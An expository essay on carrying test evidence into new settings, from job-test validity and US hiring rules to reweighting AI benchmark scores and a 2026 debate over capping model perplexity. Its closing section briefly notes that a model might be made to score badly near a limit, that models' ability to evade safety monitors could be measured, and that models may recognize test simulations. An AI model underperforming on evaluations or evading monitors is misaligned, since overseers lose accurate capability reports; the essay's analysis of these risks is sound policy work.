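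corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of workers' scores. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36 if U is 1.5, but only 0.27 if U is 1.1.

Many studies did not report U, so analysts took values from those that did and applied them to the rest. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that this had often produced estimates that were much too high. In many of the studies, researchers had tested current employees whose employer had not used the test to hire them. Such workers' scores probably vary nearly as much as applicants' scores, so U is close to 1 and there is little to correct. The revised estimate for cognitive ability was 0.31. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), the same team described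 the flaws as previously unnoticed.

The share of differences in job performance that the test accounts for is the square of the correlation, and it falls from 26 percent to about 10. The practical loss is smaller, because the expected gain from hiring high scorers is proportional to the correlation itself, which falls by about 40 percent. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, may now be the best predictor, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for this field.

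Critics replied that leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low wherever range restriction did occur. They also objected that Sackett and colleagues did not control for job complexity, and thought it too early to demote cognitive ability. Complexity matters for transfer because an average over all jobs may suit neither a surgeon nor a filing clerk. But Sackett and colleagues' default of leaving out the correction is better when nobody knows U, because an uncorrected figure is probably too low, while a borrowed value of U may push the estimate far too high.

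The revision mostly concerns the average, so it does not bring back situational specificity. But the old figure was based on hundreds of studies, and hundreds more would not have exposed the error, because analysts would have applied the same correction to them.

### Borrowing evidence under US rules

Four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines apply mainly when a hiring test has an adverse impact, such as when one racial group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. The employer then generally needs evidence that the test is valid, and the test's reputation or its publisher's advertising does not count as evidence.

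An employer may borrow another employer's study on three conditions. The study must clearly show that the test is valid. Job analyses must show that workers in both places perform substantially the same major work behaviours. And the study must have examined whether the test is fair to the groups that matter in the borrower's labour market. Even then, the employer may not rely on the study if something about it is likely to have affected validity significantly.

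The bank could meet the condition about work behaviours before it hires anyone, by comparing its clerks' tasks with those of the insurer's clerks. In 1981, Schmidt, Hunter and Kenneth Pearlman called differences in tasks a "red herring" for tests of aptitude, because they found that such differences had little effect on validity. If they are right, the Guidelines require more than the evidence justifies. Comparing tasks is more clearly worthwhile for tests of specific skills, such as typing.

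An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that the Guidelines address. The order did not itself repeal the Guidelines, and it could not change the Civil Rights Act, which still lets workers sue over a test that has a disparate impact.

### Reweighting a benchmark score

Suppose a software company wants to use a model that scores 80 percent on a programming benchmark. Of the benchmark's tasks, 80 percent are bug fixes and 20 percent are new features. The model solves 90 percent of the bug fixes and 40 percent of the features:

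0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

At the company, only 30 percent of the work is bug fixes. With the same success rates, the model would solve

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

or 55 percent of the tasks. The company also has a stricter standard than the benchmark's automated tests. If its reviewers accept three-quarters of the solutions that pass the tests, the figure falls to 0.55 × 0.75, or about 41 percent. So half of the advertised score has gone, although the model is as good as the benchmark showed.

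The last step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the company estimated the three-quarters by having its reviewers look at solutions from the benchmark, nine-tenths of which were bug fixes. The reviewers might have accepted 80 percent of the bug fixes and 30 percent of the features, which averages 75 percent on the benchmark. On the company's own mix of work, the result would be

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.30

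or 30 percent instead of 41. The company should therefore measure acceptance separately for each type of task. It should also have reviewers read some solutions that failed the tests, in case they would accept a few of those.

Reweighting also increases the margin of error if the new use consists largely of tasks that were rare in the benchmark. With 1,000 benchmark tasks, the 95 percent margin on the original score of 80 percent is about 2 points. The margin on the reweighted 55 percent is nearly 5 points, because it depends heavily on only 200 features. If a third of the company's work were security reviews, which the benchmark left out, reweighting could not supply the missing success rate.

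The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when this kind of calculation is legitimate. Their simplest transport formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

where the sum runs over the values of z. The asterisk marks the new population, and do(x) means that someone brings x about, instead of merely observing it. In one of their examples, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people's ages are different. They take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by the share of New Yorkers of that age. For the software company, x is giving the model a task, y is success and z is the type of task.

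The formula holds if, once we know z, no other difference between the two places affects the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim check this by drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking everything that may differ. The answer is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. For example, if the company's bug reports are vaguer than the benchmark's, the model may fix fewer than 90 percent of the company's bugs, and a diagram that leaves out vagueness will not show this.

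Reweighting by the wrong variable can make a prediction worse. Suppose half of the benchmark's tasks have long descriptions and half have short ones. The model solves 80 percent of the first kind and 50 percent of the second, so it scores 65 percent overall. The gap exists only because the people who wrote the benchmark happened to describe the easy tasks at length. The company's tasks are equally hard overall, but its staff fill in a form that makes every description long. Reweighting by length predicts a score of 80 percent, but the model would still score 65 percent because the longer descriptions don't make the tasks easier.

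### The extrapolator's circle

To use the calculation, the company has to know that the model would fix 90 percent of its own bugs. It could find out by trying the model on them, but then it would hardly need the benchmark. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To justify extrapolating to a new case, we seem to need to know so much about that case that extrapolating is unnecessary.

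Steel's solution is to learn how a process works in the case people can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. Researchers are not allowed to feed it to people to see which animal they resemble, but they could compare how human, rat and mouse livers process it and how much of it ends up bound to DNA. On those points people resembled rats more than mice. This was evidence that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, and researchers could gather it without already knowing whether it does.

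The same approach would have helped with the medical chatbots that did well when tested alone but badly when members of the public used them. A benchmark tests mainly whether the model can name the right condition, but the patient also has to describe the symptoms and recognize which suggestion matters. Someone who suspected problems at those two stages could have checked by reading a few dozen conversations before running a large trial.

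Steel's method requires people to know the stages, and researchers understand the inside of a language model far less well than the liver. They can observe what goes into a model, what comes out and what people do next, so the method works best when the old and new uses differ at those points. It works less well when the model might fail on the new tasks for reasons nobody can see from outside.

A small trial in the new setting is a useful check on such hidden differences. Suppose the company considers its estimate of 55 percent uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It tries 50 of its own tasks and the model solves 20, or 40 percent, with a standard error of about 7 points. Weighting each figure by its precision gives

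(55 ÷ 10² + 40 ÷ 7²) ÷ (1 ÷ 10² + 1 ÷ 7²) ≈ 45

so the best estimate is about 45 percent. Neither the benchmark nor the trial would have given a better figure alone. Schmidt and Hunter recommended much the same for employers whose past evidence was not strong enough to make a local study unnecessary.

### What officials ask for

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commit to evaluations with high internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity here means, roughly, that test results are a good proxy for how the model behaves outside the test.

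The code also lets a company borrow evidence. The company does not need to bring in independent evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already shown to be safe. The new model must raise no new risk scenarios and must not score higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company must also know of no difference in the model's design, capabilities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. A company can meet this last condition more easily by looking less carefully for differences. The similar American rule for employers who borrow a study avoids this weakness by requiring job analyses that show similarity.

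In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. Its 2023 risk management framework recommends that organizations demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which they will use it, and document how far the results generalize. A 2024 supplement on generative AI advises against extrapolating from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. It also warns that results on exams designed for people do not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in the same field. In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks and invited comments.

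These are sensible requirements, but neither the code nor NIST's framework specifies how similar two sets of conditions have to be. A company could satisfy the wording with a paragraph about the limits of its tests. Success rates for each type of task would be more useful to a buyer, who could then reweight them to match its own mix of tasks.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether a measure that works well in research would also work as a limit on AI development. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

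log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values of the formula are better. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. The post included OpenAI's own figures. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured them on its internal source code and that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross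 a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman discussed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

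Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki also argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. If so, a limit on perplexity could hold back dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results. Companies could raise a model's loss without weakening the model.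 And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as between 0.902 and 0.904, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's own graph also shows little difference between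 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly the relationship changes. He predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent) the rate of the best open models. He concluded that if this held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

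The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was much faster, at 22 points in about eleven months. But reasoning models arrived in that period, and Ivanov's sample left out that jump because it contained only reasoning models. His estimate may therefore be too low for a period with another invention of that size. It also comes from years in which nobody had capped perplexity. With a cap, companies would move money and staff to training that it did not restrict, and progress at a fixed perplexity would probably speed up. Pearl and Bareinboim use do(x) to distinguish setting a quantity, as a cap would, from observing it.

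All the evidence that lower perplexity goes with greater capability comes from developers who were trying to minimize it. A limit on perplexity would give them a reason to keep it high, much as an airline's questionnaire gives trainee pilots a reason to hide their anxiety. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to something that occurs in the text, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones.

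Comparing companies is easier. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.63, and only the second model would break a lower limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference, and Ivanov made this kind of correction. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for testing every company's models. Ivanov's results changed little whether he used code, web pages or other text, which suggests the choice of texts would not matter much.

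Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity as part of a wider scheme, because even an incomplete limit would slow development. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or someone broke it.

Kaplan would instead track three things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For the first, he suggests a number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from benchmark scores in roughly the way chess players are rated. The index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But using it would bring back the problems of benchmarks, since models with similar index scores can differ widely at real work. A company close to the limit would also have a reason to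 make its model score badly.

Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan's second measure tests this directly, so nobody has to infer it from how well a model predicts text. However, developers usually run such tests in simulations, and a model may recognize that it is in one.
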